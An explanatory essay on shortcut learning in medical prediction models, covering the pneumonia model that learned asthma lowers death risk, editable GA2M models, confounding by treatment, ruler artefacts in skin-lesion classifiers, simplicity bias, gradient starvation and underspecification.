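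The explanation for the pattern is also an inference. It came from doctors who knew how hospitals treat pneumonia patients with asthma. The 46 variables describe the patients' condition, not their treatment, and the papers don't compare the care of patients with and without asthma. The explanation is plausible, but whether it makes the pattern an error is a separate question.

### Why the neural network stayed out of the clinic

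The group had planned a clinical trial, and its most accurate model, a neural network, was the obvious candidate. According to Caruana and colleagues, they held the network back because they worried about what else it might have learned. They could think of several ways to correct the asthma pattern, but the rule learner had exposed that pattern by luck, and the more accurate network had probably learned other dangerous patterns that the rules did not contain.

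Their example was pregnancy. If pregnant women with pneumonia also receive especially aggressive care, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk of death and so recommend sending them home. This was hypothetical for the MedisGroups patients, because pregnancy was not among the 46 variables. But it explains why correcting the asthma pattern would not have been enough. People can only correct a pattern they suspect, and only the asthma rule had given them a reason to suspect one.

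In 1997, Cooper and colleagues had already described the "black-box nature" of neural networks as a weakness, because it was hard to inspect what a trained network had learned or to add medical knowledge to it. Their network had about 600 weights, and no single weight represented asthma. Logistic regression has one weight for each term, so a doctor can look for weights with the wrong sign. The group's logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they went ahead with it because they could easily change its asthma weight to zero or a positive number.

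Models of this kind have been tested with doctors. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which clinicians could see the output of a model that predicted death. The clinicians used fewer hospital resources, and their patients did no worse.

In the same paper, the neural network still looked attractive on its test results. At one cut-off it would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, whereas doctors had sent 280. Five patients in each group had a dire outcome. Cooper and colleagues extrapolated to American emergency departments and estimated savings of almost $1.5 billion a year, though they stressed that the figure was preliminary. But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and the calculation assumed that they would have done just as well at home. If hospital care had saved any of those 132, the test would still have counted them as safe to send home.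 Cooper and colleagues discuss this assumption without mentioning asthma.

### A model made of readable curves

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues tried to get the accuracy of a neural network from a model that people could read. They used a GA2M, short for generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, its formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

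Here p is the predicted probability of death, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which the team calls the risk score. The baseline β₀ is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, that gives the points to add or subtract at each value. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, and a reader can view it as a coloured map. Each fⱼ can take any shape in a GA2M, whereas in logistic regression it has to be a straight line.

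The model converts a total score s into a probability using the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A baseline death rate of about 10% corresponds to a score of −2.2. For an 86-year-old with a temperature above 41.5°C, the pneumonia model adds 0.35 for age and at least 1 for fever. If the patient's other features add nothing, the total is at least −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, and the predicted risk is at least 30%.

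The program first fits the single-feature curves, building each from many small decision trees. It then searches for pairs of features that explain some of the curves' remaining error and adds the most useful ones. For pneumonia, it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which made 56 terms with the 46 curves. It then shifts each term to average zero over the training patients, so that someone can delete a term without raising or lowering everyone's predicted risk.

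On the 4,352 test patients, the GA2M had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.846 for random forests (large collections of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error. Much of the GA2M's lead over logistic regression seems to come from the curves it fits to continuous features such as age. In the 1990s, experts had cut these features into bands for logistic regression. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

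### What the curves exposed

The asthma term lowered the risk score, as it had in the 1990s, and so did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, get earlier and more aggressive care, and they recommended investigating both terms and probably correcting them. *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017), a set of lecture slides, adds heart disease to the list. The rule learner had found nothing about chest pain or heart disease, so the data, at least, justified the fear of unknown patterns. Caruana believes the old neural network had learned these patterns, but again, nobody tested this.

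The explanation for chest pain is weaker than the one for asthma. The 1997 paper lists the variable as "pleuritic" chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing in that is often a symptom of the pneumonia itself. If the pneumonia caused the pain, the variable doesn't identify people with a long history of heart trouble who are already under a doctor's care. The pain might instead bring otherwise healthy people to hospital early, or be more common in a milder form of the disease.

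The curve for heart rate revealed a different kind of problem, in how the data was recorded. Risk was high for very slow and very fast heart rates, but the model didn't distinguish between rates from 40 to 120. The team looked into this and found that no patients had a recorded rate in that range, while 91% had a heart rate of zero. According to a note under a table in the 1997 paper, the database used zero both for normal values and for values nobody had written down, and there is no way to tell the two apart.

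This coding could cause problems in a new hospital. If a nurse there entered a normal pulse of 80, the model would estimate the risk from a part of the curve based on no patients. Testing the model on another hospital's raw data could reveal this fault but would probably miss the asthma pattern.

The zeros also make other curves hard to interpret. A zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, can mean either that the patient wasn't tested or that the result was normal. Patients with a zero had a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues took this as a sign that doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy, but it may only mean that people with healthy kidneys survive more often.

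Some oddities had no obvious link to treatment or coding. Risk jumped at about age 67 and again at 86, then seemed to fall after 100. The team thought the first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. The fall after 100 was probably because there were so few patients that old. The curves showed that the model rated a 105-year-old as lower risk than a 95-year-old, but the team had to judge which patterns were real.

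Caruana has since told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model ever trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the intended use. Nobody can have checked every model, so his claim is best read as a warning from long experience. These patterns are also harder to find in larger models. An expert can review the pneumonia model's 56 terms, but the 2015 paper's second model, which predicted readmission to hospital, had more than 4,000. For that model, the team showed only the terms that mattered most for a given patient.

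### Four ways to repair the asthma term

Caruana and colleagues mention several possible repairs. Three of them involve retraining and would work on a neural network as well.

The simplest fix is to remove the asthma column and retrain the model. Caruana later warned that this doesn't solve the problem. In the MedisGroups data, a model can still infer asthma because another column counts how many of ten listed diseases a patient has, and asthma is one of the ten. If the count is two and the columns for the other nine diseases show only diabetes, the second disease must be asthma. Even logistic regression can use this, because it only has to add and subtract columns. The model could therefore still treat asthma as protective, with no asthma term to reveal it.

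A second option is to leave patients with asthma out of the training data. The model would then score a new patient with asthma on the other findings alone. Asthma would no longer lower the predicted risk, but it would not raise it either, even though doctors consider the condition dangerous.

The third is to change the labels, recording every patient with asthma as having died. The model would certainly stop recommending that these patients be sent home. But its output would no longer be a probability of death, a problem the paper calls "confounding care with death". The model would probably also assign a higher risk to every patient with wheezing or other findings that often accompany asthma.

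With a GA2M there is a fourth option, which is to edit the trained model. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana and colleagues don't give the size of the term as a number, so suppose that asthma subtracts 0.3 from the score. For the feverish 86-year-old, the edits would work like this:

| Asthma term | Total score | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
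| −0.3, as learned | −1.15 | 24% |
| 0, after deletion | −0.85 | 30% |
| +0.3, after redrawing | −0.55 | 37% |

It is hard to decide how high to set the new term, because the records contain no patients with asthma who stayed at home. Caruana gave the North Carolina Medical Journal a similar example, in which a hospital gives aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition, so its data can't show the risk of going without. The +0.3 would have to come from doctors' judgement or from other studies. The edited model would probably also score slightly worse on the held-out test, because the patients with asthma in that test received the same good care.

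### Editing one term when others overlap with it

Caruana recommends keeping a suspicious feature in the model during training and correcting it afterwards. If developers remove it beforehand, they can't see the problem and will find it harder to fix. As long as asthma has its own term in the model, that term should absorb most of the effect.

The asthma term won't necessarily absorb the whole effect. When features overlap, a model can often divide an effect between them in more than one way and still make identical predictions. For example, one model might subtract 0.3 for asthma and ignore the number of diseases. A second might give asthma no points, subtract 0.3 for every disease in the count, and add an extra 0.3 for each of the other nine diseases. The two adjustments cancel out for a patient with diabetes, but a patient with asthma still gets the 0.3 subtraction. Both models give every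 patient the same risk, but an expert looking at the second would see an asthma term of zero and find nothing to correct.

The real pneumonia model was less extreme. Its asthma term was visibly negative, and its curve for the number of diseases rose slightly between one and three instead of falling. But the terms for wheezing, chronic lung disease or the disease count could still have contained part of the asthma effect, and deleting the asthma term would have left that part in place. Retraining after the deletion could make the problem worse, because the overlapping terms could then absorb the whole effect. Caruana and colleagues note that the curves change when someone adds or removes a correlated feature and retrains.

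Pair terms, which score two features together, create the same difficulty. The points for asthma could be in the asthma curve or in the pair term for asthma and age, and according to the slides, an edit may just move an effect from one term to another. Training reduces this risk by fitting the single-feature curves first, then fitting the pair terms only to what those curves leave unexplained.

A team that had edited the asthma term could check the edit by taking the records of patients with asthma, changing asthma to "no", lowering the disease count by one, and running the model again. If the predicted risk went up, the model's other terms would still be lowering predicted risk because of asthma.

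## Was the asthma pattern a mistake?

The pneumonia model correctly predicted fewer deaths among patients with asthma than among other patients. But the doctors wanted to know how patients with asthma would do at home, which the records could not show.

### Two different probabilities

P(death | asthma) is the probability of death among pneumonia patients with asthma. Anyone with the records can calculate it by dividing the number of these patients who died by their total number. The result is their death rate under whatever care their doctors chose.

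To decide whom to send home, doctors need to know P(death if sent home | asthma), the share of patients with asthma who would die if all of them were sent home. Nobody can measure this share, because no hospital sends them all home.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose 1,000 patients with asthma arrive with pneumonia, and doctors put 900 of them in intensive care and send 100 home. Suppose also that the groups are otherwise alike, so the 900 would have died at the same rate as the 100 if they had gone home too.

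| Patients with asthma | Number | Death rate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| In intensive care | 900 | 5% | 45 |
| Sent home | 100 | 25% | 25 |
| All, under usual care | 1,000 | 7% | 70 |
| All, if everyone went home | 1,000 | 25% | 250 |

If 11% of other pneumonia patients die, a model trained on these records will correctly learn that asthma goes with a lower risk. If a hospital sent every patient with asthma home on that basis, it would have 250 deaths instead of 70.

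The real data were even less informative. The MedisGroups database covered only hospital patients, so it would have left out the 100 in the example who went home. It would have shown a 5% death rate for asthma, and the 25% rate would not have appeared.

A held-out test would confirm the 7%. If developers set aside 300 of the 1,000 patients at random, they should expect about 21 deaths, or 7%. External validation would also find about 7% at any hospital that puts nine in ten of these patients in intensive care. A model that predicted 25%, the figure the doctors needed, would fail both tests because it would predict 75 deaths among the 300. In his lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana makes the same point about the real model, whose test score rose because it had learned patterns like this one.

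If another hospital put only half of its patients with asthma in intensive care, 15% of them would die, compared with 11% of other patients. The developers would see that their model underestimated the risk there, but they might well conclude that this hospital's patients were sicker. If they retrained the model on the hospital's records, it would predict 15%, which is still not the risk these patients would face at home.

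The 7% is the right figure for Caruana's insurer, so what the model learned about asthma is "not necessarily right or wrong", as Caruana puts it. But the figure suits the insurer only as long as the prediction doesn't affect anyone's care. An insurer that stopped paying for intensive care for "low-risk" patients with asthma would be making the doctors' decision, and 7% is the wrong figure for that.

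### Why did the patients with asthma survive?

The example assumes that intensive care saved these patients. Doctors gave that explanation for the real patients, but published accounts of it differ. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues wrote that pneumonia patients with asthma usually went directly to intensive care. In 2017 Caruana was more cautious, writing that these patients "probably" entered hospital immediately, or "possibly even" intensive care, and that they also sought help sooner. The introduction to his North Carolina Medical Journal interview mentions that patients sought care early and received good care, but doesn't mention intensive care.

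Whether asthma patients could safely be sent home depends on which explanation is right. If intensive care kept them alive, sending them home would be very dangerous. If they came in early, with milder pneumonia, some really were at lower risk when the doctor saw them, and more of them could have recovered at home with antibiotics.

Later studies have found the same pattern in other countries and decades. *The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease* (Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues, 2014) used records of every hospital stay in Switzerland from 2002 to 2010. It matched 2,700 pneumonia patients who had asthma with 2,700 who had no chronic lung disease, by age, sex and month of admission. In hospital, 1.4% of the patients with asthma died, compared with 4.8% of the others. The Swiss team believed they were the first to describe this, but the pneumonia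 project had noticed it two decades earlier.

There are several rival explanations, and age is the easiest to check. *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014) covered 4,079 pneumonia patients. Those with asthma were 57 years old on average and the others 66, so age could explain part of a raw difference in deaths. It can't explain the Swiss result, because of the matching, and it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern in the American data, since the 2015 model had a separate curve for age and its asthma term was still negative.

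Milder illness is a more plausible explanation. The patients with asthma in Terraneo's study had less severe pneumonia on arrival, according to standard severity scores. They died about as often as other patients, but there were only 139 of them, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Doctors may also admit people with lung disease more readily, and a hospital that admits more mild cases will have a lower death rate even if its care doesn't prevent any deaths. *Relationship between the Use of Inhaled Steroids for Chronic Respiratory Diseases* covers 473 pneumonia patients with asthma, chronic bronchitis or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Those who used steroid inhalers were about twice as likely to be admitted to hospital, but no more likely to die. They may have had worse lungs, or their doctors may have been more cautious.

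The pneumonia model already adjusted partly for how ill patients were, because its inputs included blood tests, vital signs and X-ray findings. Milder illness could explain the asthma term only where those measurements did not reflect it.

The inhalers themselves might help. Dusemund's team suggested that inhaled steroids could reduce inflammation in the lungs, and the review *Adjuvant Inhaled Corticosteroids in Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Kukhon and Festic, 2021) concluded that some groups of patients may benefit. But Terraneo and colleagues found no difference in outcomes between patients with asthma who regularly used these inhalers and those who didn't. The study of 473 patients found no effect on deaths, but with only ten deaths it was unlikely to detect one.

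Another possibility is that asthma changes how the body fights infection. Zein and Erzurum (2017), in *Asthma Associated with Decreased Sepsis-Related Mortality*, compared 23,386 American hospital patients who had asthma with 203,603 who did not. All had pneumonia, a urinary infection or a skin infection. After adjustment for age, sex, income, race and other diseases, patients with asthma had 59% lower odds of dying. They also did better with urinary and skin infections, where inhalers and close attention to breathing would not obviously help. Zein and Erzurum suspect that an immune system already active because of asthma clears infections faster.

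In the same study, patients with asthma had about 20% lower odds of being in intensive care, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they survived because they went there more often. The figures from the study of 473 patients with lung disease don't fit it well either, since 226 entered hospital and only 19 went to intensive care. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* looked at people with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were all in intensive care already, so going there can't by itself explain why 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of the 2,327 without asthma.

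The Pittsburgh doctors' explanation could still be right. Zein and Erzurum's study did not adjust its odds for how ill people were on arrival, and patients who arrive less ill need intensive care less. American hospitals in 1987 may also have had different habits. Testing the explanation would require checking whether doctors at those 78 hospitals put patients with asthma in intensive care more readily than equally ill patients without it.

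The Swiss team (Dusemund and colleagues) indirectly tested the idea that patients with asthma do better because they and their doctors react sooner. People with heart failure are also under close medical supervision, so if the idea were right, they should have the same advantage. But 12.5% of them died, compared with 9.4% of their matched controls, which the team took as evidence against the idea. This evidence is weak because heart failure makes pneumonia more dangerous however early treatment starts.

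The evidence is less consistent for the other chronic lung diseases, which the 2015 model also scored as protective. Among the Swiss patients, 5.8% of those with COPD died, compared with 6.7% of their controls. But Respiratory Therapy reported that in a Yale study of 8,395 people hospitalized with COVID-19, patients with COPD had 40% higher odds of death, while those with asthma had 35% lower odds.

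Good care probably explains some of the asthma pattern, but nobody knows how much. If treated at home, patients with asthma could face a far higher risk than other patients, or a risk that isn't much different. The doctors were still right to distrust the rule, since an unnecessary hospital stay is a much smaller mistake than sending home a patient who then dies.

### When a hospital acts on an accurate prediction

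The idea that using a model is a medical intervention goes back at least to the 1997 pneumonia comparison, according to van Amsterdam and colleagues, whose radiotherapy example described a model that harms patients while its AUC rises. They analyse a simple setting with one yes-or-no treatment, one yes-or-no fact about each patient, and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. Even in this setting, good performance on past data, including external validation, does not guarantee that patients will benefit when the hospital acts on the predictions.

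They call a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy if using it makes some patients worse off while its AUC stays the same or rises. In their simulations, this happened with treatments of ordinary strength, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

The asthma model would behave differently, because its accuracy would fall once the hospital acted on it. Suppose the hospital in the invented example also has 1,000 pneumonia patients without asthma, of whom 11% die, and uses a crude model that ranks everyone without asthma as higher risk. Under usual care the model's AUC is 0.56. Once the hospital sends all the patients with asthma home, they become the group most likely to die, and the AUC falls to 0.38, which is worse than guessing. The mistake would therefore show up in the hospital's own figures, but only after the extra deaths. In practice it would also be harder to see, because only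 3.4% of the patients in Terraneo's study had asthma, and even a large rise in deaths in so small a group would barely change the AUC for all patients.

A falling AUC isn't a reliable warning sign either. Suppose a hospital used to give nobody a certain drug and now gives it to patients whom a model ranks as high risk. If the drug works, many of those patients survive, and the AUC falls because using the model helped them. Van Amsterdam's team warn that a hospital might then withdraw a useful model. To interpret the change in AUC, the hospital has to know how it treated patients before it used the model.

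They prove a similar result about calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual death rates. In their setting, if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, using it has not changed outcomes. Either patients received the same treatment as before, or treatment changed only for people on whom it had no effect. In the asthma example, if the hospital sent everyone home, the 7% prediction could remain correct only if home were as safe as usual care.

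This is a problem for regulators because the American and European guidance that van Amsterdam's team reviewed recommends monitoring models after release mostly by checking predictive performance. The team want hospitals to track changes in treatment and patients' health as well.

### How to estimate the risk at home

The direct method would be to send randomly chosen patients home, but the pneumonia researchers had rejected that as unethical. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues proposed randomising the clinicians instead, so that only some could consult the model. The model would look useful if the clinicians who could consult it sent more patients home and their patients did at least as well as the other clinicians' patients. Van Amsterdam's team recommend much the same design, a cluster-randomised trial, as the best way to show that a model is safe to use.

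Such a trial measures the model's average effect across all patients, which can hide harm to a small group. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial of a pneumonia model in 1,743 patients. If 3.4% of them had asthma, that would be about 60 people, split between the two arms.

The alternative is to use records that include patients treated at home. The pneumonia project had such records in its second, smaller dataset, and in 1997 its researchers planned to build models predicting each patient's outcome separately for hospital and home. The models in the 2005 paper gave only one risk per patient. One of the winning neural network's extra training tasks was to predict where a patient had been treated, but the place of treatment wasn't an input, so a doctor couldn't use the network to compare hospital with home.

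In that paper Cooper and colleagues defended their assumption that patients would have done equally well at home. They argued that the model would send home only patients with a very low predicted risk, and that it took many facts about each patient into account. Neither argument helps with asthma, because if a patient's predicted risk is low thanks to good hospital care, a strict cut-off won't keep that patient in hospital, and more facts about the patient don't show how much the care lowered the risk.

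*A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* reports seven deaths among the 1,575 patients from the same smaller dataset whom the rule placed in its three lowest risk classes. This is somewhat reassuring about low-risk patients in general, but doctors had already decided which of them to admit, so the result doesn't show what would have happened if all 1,575 had gone home.

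Records of home treatment can understate the risk because doctors tend to send home the patients who look well. Suppose half of the 1,000 patients with asthma have mild pneumonia and half have severe pneumonia, and that at home 10% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe ones would die. If everyone went home, 25% would die, as before. But the doctors send home 80 mild cases and 20 severe ones, and eight of each die. The death rate among patients at home is 16%, well below the true risk of 25%.

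The remedy is to calculate the rate at home for each level of severity and then weight it by how common that level is among all patients with asthma:

P(death if sent home | asthma) = Σₛ P(death | sent home, asthma, severity s) × P(severity s | asthma)

Here that gives 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.25, the correct answer. The method works only if the recorded severity captures everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the patients' survival. A doctor's impression that somebody "looks bad" often isn't in the records. The doctors must also have sent home some patients at every severity level. In the example, the 40% for severe cases comes from 20 people, and it couldn't have been calculated if the doctors had sent none of them home.

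A model built this way estimates a separate risk for each option, which statisticians call prediction under intervention. For a patient with asthma in the first example, it would estimate a risk of 5% in intensive care and 25% at home. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend such models, or models that directly estimate the difference between the options, whenever the aim is to choose a treatment.

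### Is it a shortcut at all?

Some researchers would call the asthma pattern confounding by treatment rather than a shortcut. In their view, the model learned a true fact about the patients, whose asthma was linked to survival through the care they received. It predicted who would die under usual care, as its developers intended, and these researchers see the mistake as using those predictions to answer a different question. Van Amsterdam's team likewise distinguish their problem from research on removing spurious correlations, such as those involving rulers and hospital tokens.

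Sending asthma patients home changes the conditions under which the model learned, much as a new clinic's photographs do, and the pattern then fails. The asthma case is unusual only because the model's own advice caused the change. The pattern was true in the training data, but so was the one in the Stanford collection, where rulers did appear more often beside cancers.

The wider definition of a shortcut, which includes a change of use, covers both cases, but the difference between them still matters to anyone trying to fix a model. A skin classifier that relies on rulers could improve if it were trained on photographs from a clinic that measures every mole. But adding a million records from hospitals that treat asthma aggressively would only make the estimate of 7% more precise.

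## Why does training pick up such signals, and why does a held-out test reward them?

If a ruler in the picture helps predict the label, a network that uses the ruler will match the training labels more closely than one that ignores it. Because training scores the network only on that match, it rewards using the ruler.

### How much a ruler is worth

Suppose a collection has 1,000 images of skin lesions, 200 of them malignant. Rulers appear in 60% of the malignant images and 15% of the benign ones.

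| | Malignant | Benign | Total | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 120 | 120 | 240 | 50% |
| No ruler | 80 | 680 | 760 | 10.5% |
| All images | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

A program that could detect only the ruler should put the chance of cancer at 50% when an image has a ruler and at about 10.5% when it doesn't. Its AUC would be 0.725. If we pair each malignant image with each benign one, only the malignant image has a ruler in 51% of pairs (0.60 × 0.85), and the program ranks those correctly. In another 43%, both images have a ruler or neither does, and each of these ties counts as half a correct ranking.

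A real network combines the ruler with everything else in the picture. Classifiers usually do this on the log-odds scale, as the pneumonia model did, because independent pieces of evidence can simply be added on that scale. A ruler adds log(0.60/0.15), or about 1.39, and its absence adds log(0.40/0.85), or about −0.75. If a lesion's appearance alone suggests a 30% chance of cancer, a ruler raises that chance to 63%, and its absence lowers it to 17%.

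Training usually gives each image a penalty, or loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right answer. A network that answered 20% for every image would have an average loss of 0.500. Using only the ruler lowers the loss to 0.422. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, whether the improvement comes from the skin or from the ruler beside it.

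Even a network that read the lesion perfectly might still need the ruler to be as accurate as possible. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) make this argument about surgical ink in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The doctor who drew the marks may have known things that the image doesn't show, so the most accurate possible predictor on a collection of such images has to use the ink. The same may well be true of rulers, since a dermatologist who measures a mole may have felt it or heard that it was growing. If dermatologists decided what to measure only from what the photograph shows, a perfect reader of lesions would gain nothing from the ruler, though it would probably still help real classifiers a little because they are imperfect.

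### What the held-out test measures

If the developers set aside 300 of the 1,000 images at random, they should expect about 60 malignant images and 240 benign ones, with a ruler in about 36 of each. The proportions are the same as in training, so the ruler is just as useful in the test.

The test can even favour the wrong model. Suppose that 80% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones look suspicious, whether or not there is a ruler. One model uses only the lesion's appearance. The other also uses the ruler, and gives these chances of cancer:

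- suspicious lesion with a ruler: 80%
- suspicious lesion without a ruler: 32%
- unsuspicious lesion with a ruler: 20%
- unsuspicious lesion without a ruler: 3%

Both models flag any lesion whose predicted chance of being malignant is above 15%. The next table compares them on the original collection and two new ones, assuming 20% of lesions are malignant in each.

| Images | Lesion only: AUC | Lesion only: sensitivity / specificity | Lesion and ruler: AUC | Lesion and ruler: sensitivity / specificity |
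|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 0.80 | 80% / 80% | 0.87 | 92% / 68% |
| Phone photographs, no rulers | 0.80 | 80% / 80% | 0.80 | 80% / 80% |
| Clinic with a ruler in every picture | 0.80 | 80% / 80% | 0.80 | 100% / 0% |

The model that uses the ruler has the higher AUC on the held-out test, so a developer would reasonably choose it. Based on the test, it should miss 16 of every 200 cancers, but on phone photographs it misses 40. At the clinic that measures everything, it gives even an unsuspicious mole a 20% probability of cancer, so it flags all 800 benign lesions. The Heidelberg team saw a real network do much the same with one of their scale bars. The program that uses only rulers does worse still. It gives every phone photograph 10.5% and every picture from the measuring clinic 50%, so its AUC drops to 0.5 in both places.

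Real scans can produce the same misleading scores. *SpurBreast* (2025), which introduced a breast MRI dataset for studying this problem, searched more than 100 features of patients, devices and imaging protocols. It found that two of them, the strength of the scanner's magnet and the orientation of the image, stood out as misleading signals. Networks trained on data in which these signals correlated with the diagnosis had high validation accuracy but failed on test data without that correlation.

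A test at another hospital can reveal that a model relies on a signal like the magnet or the ruler, but the asthma pattern would still hold there if doctors treat asthma the same way.

### Why a comparison with doctors can flatter the model

Suppose dermatologists judge the same 1,000 images by the lesion's appearance, exactly as well as the lesion-only model does. The model that uses rulers will outperform them, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.80, though it is no better at judging lesions. The dermatologists can see the rulers too, but they can't know that in this collection a ruler multiplies the odds of cancer by four.

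The comparison is also unfair because the model can benefit from the judgement of the doctor who measured or marked the lesion, while the people it is compared with are trying to judge the lesion themselves from the photograph alone. Without a count of rulers in the Stanford team's test images, it is unclear whether this affected the team's result.

### A preference for simple features

So far the ruler has been one of several clues, weighted no more heavily than its predictive value justifies. Networks can even ignore a clue that is harder to learn when it predicts just as well as the easier one, or better.

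Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images by placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always went with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the two classes apart. They trained four well-known kinds of image network on 50,000 of these images, and all four reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers randomly swapped the digits between test images, the networks did no better than chance. Swapping the photographs instead did not change their accuracy, even though a network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4% right.

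Shah and colleagues define "simple" exactly in a second set of tests, which used lists of numbers. A feature is simpler if the boundary between the classes needs fewer straight pieces. The simplest feature needed only one piece but gave the right answer only 95% of the time, while the others needed several and were always right. The networks used the simplest feature alone and stopped at about 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed it, the same networks learned the complex features from the same number of examples and reached 100%.

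These tasks are artificial, chosen to make the contrast as sharp as possible. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that misleading features in real data tend to be the simple ones. That is plausible for rulers, which have straight edges and evenly spaced marks in every picture, while melanomas vary widely.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They measured how much more a network relied on a feature than a statistically optimal classifier would, which is a fairer standard than expecting the network to ignore the feature.

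In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape helped predict the label. The square's colour was right 90% of the time. When the circle was larger, the network relied on it too heavily, even when its colour was less reliable. The researchers also used pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the bird itself was 99% predictive. As they made the background more predictive in training, accuracy on birds shown against mismatched backgrounds fell far more than an optimal classifier's would have. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network rely more on the bird.

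Rulers cover few pixels, so size alone can't explain why a model would rely on them. If rulers are highly available, it is probably because they look so alike. Nobody has measured how available a ruler is compared with the features of a melanoma.

Hermann and colleagues found hardly any preference for easy features in linear models, but a clear one after adding a single nonlinear layer. Logistic regression, a linear model, still learned the asthma pattern. That pattern was true in the data, so a model could learn it without preferring easy features.

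### How one feature starves another

Networks often fail to learn a second feature partly because of how training updates their weights. In a yes-or-no task, each example changes the weights in proportion to the gap between the label (1 for malignant, 0 for benign) and the predicted probability. For a malignant image, the gap is 0.50 when the network predicts 0.50, but only 0.02 once it predicts 0.98. If a shortcut has already brought the prediction close to the label, the network learns little else from that image.

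*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, after the gradient, the signal used in training to adjust the network's weights. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed a theory of the effect and proved that, in a simplified network with two linked features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

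They also showed the effect with points on a flat surface. At first, the network needed both the horizontal and the vertical position to separate two classes, and it learned a curved boundary. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal position. Neither longer training nor several standard remedies for overfitting helped.

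In a more realistic test, researchers trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in 162,000 photographs of celebrities, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. The network was right 94.6% of the time on average, but only 40.4% in the group where it did worst. A change to the training formula raised that figure to 83.2%, so the photographs did contain the information needed to do better on that group. The same change lowered average accuracy to 91.6%, so a developer who looked only at the average would have kept the original network.

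Another of their experiments is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network was mostly using the rule that worked best for images like those it was trained on. It had to sort handwritten digits, coloured red or green, into low and high. Its accuracy was 91.1% in training and 23.7% on a test set with the colours reversed. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict the label correctly at most 75% of the time, while colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images. The best possible classifier for those images would have followed the colour whenever the two disagreed, and would have scored only 10% on the reversed test.

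Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every game. A network trained on the book can learn either to play chess or to follow the arrows. In their view, following arrows would do no harm by itself, but once a network has learned to do so, training no longer pushes it to learn chess. They add that starvation can be useful, since it may keep a network from learning weak features that would lead to overfitting.

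Starvation should be severe only when the shortcut is nearly perfect. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) notes that shortcuts let a network easily become very confident. In the invented collection, a ruler raises the chance of cancer only to 50%, which is too low for that. If the network begins by answering 20% for every image, the pushes from all 1,000 images add up to 320. After it has fully learned the link between rulers and cancer, they add up to 263. This crude measure suggests that most of the push to learn from the lesion would remain.

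### Equal scores, different models

Sometimes a shortcut scores only as well as the intended rule, as in the star and moon pictures of Geirhos and colleagues, where shape and position both gave perfect answers. Chance may then decide which rule a model learns. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish this from cases like the ink, where the highest score requires the shortcut. In those cases, every well-trained model should have the same fault.

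They tested the idea on a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random numbers used to set some starting weights. On 3,712 ordinary test images, the ten had similar AUCs. On 287 images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data, the AUCs varied more, and the increase was larger than the smaller sample would easily explain (p = 0.007). Two of the versions gave risk estimates that were almost equally well calibrated on each of the four familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the new camera.

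The equivalent test for a skin-disease classifier is less convincing. Ten versions had similar overall accuracy, but their accuracy varied more on the 798 images of patients with type IV skin, a fairly dark type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale (p = 0.03). The researchers tested four skin types, which gives about an 11% chance of at least one result that strong by luck, and they call the finding exploratory.

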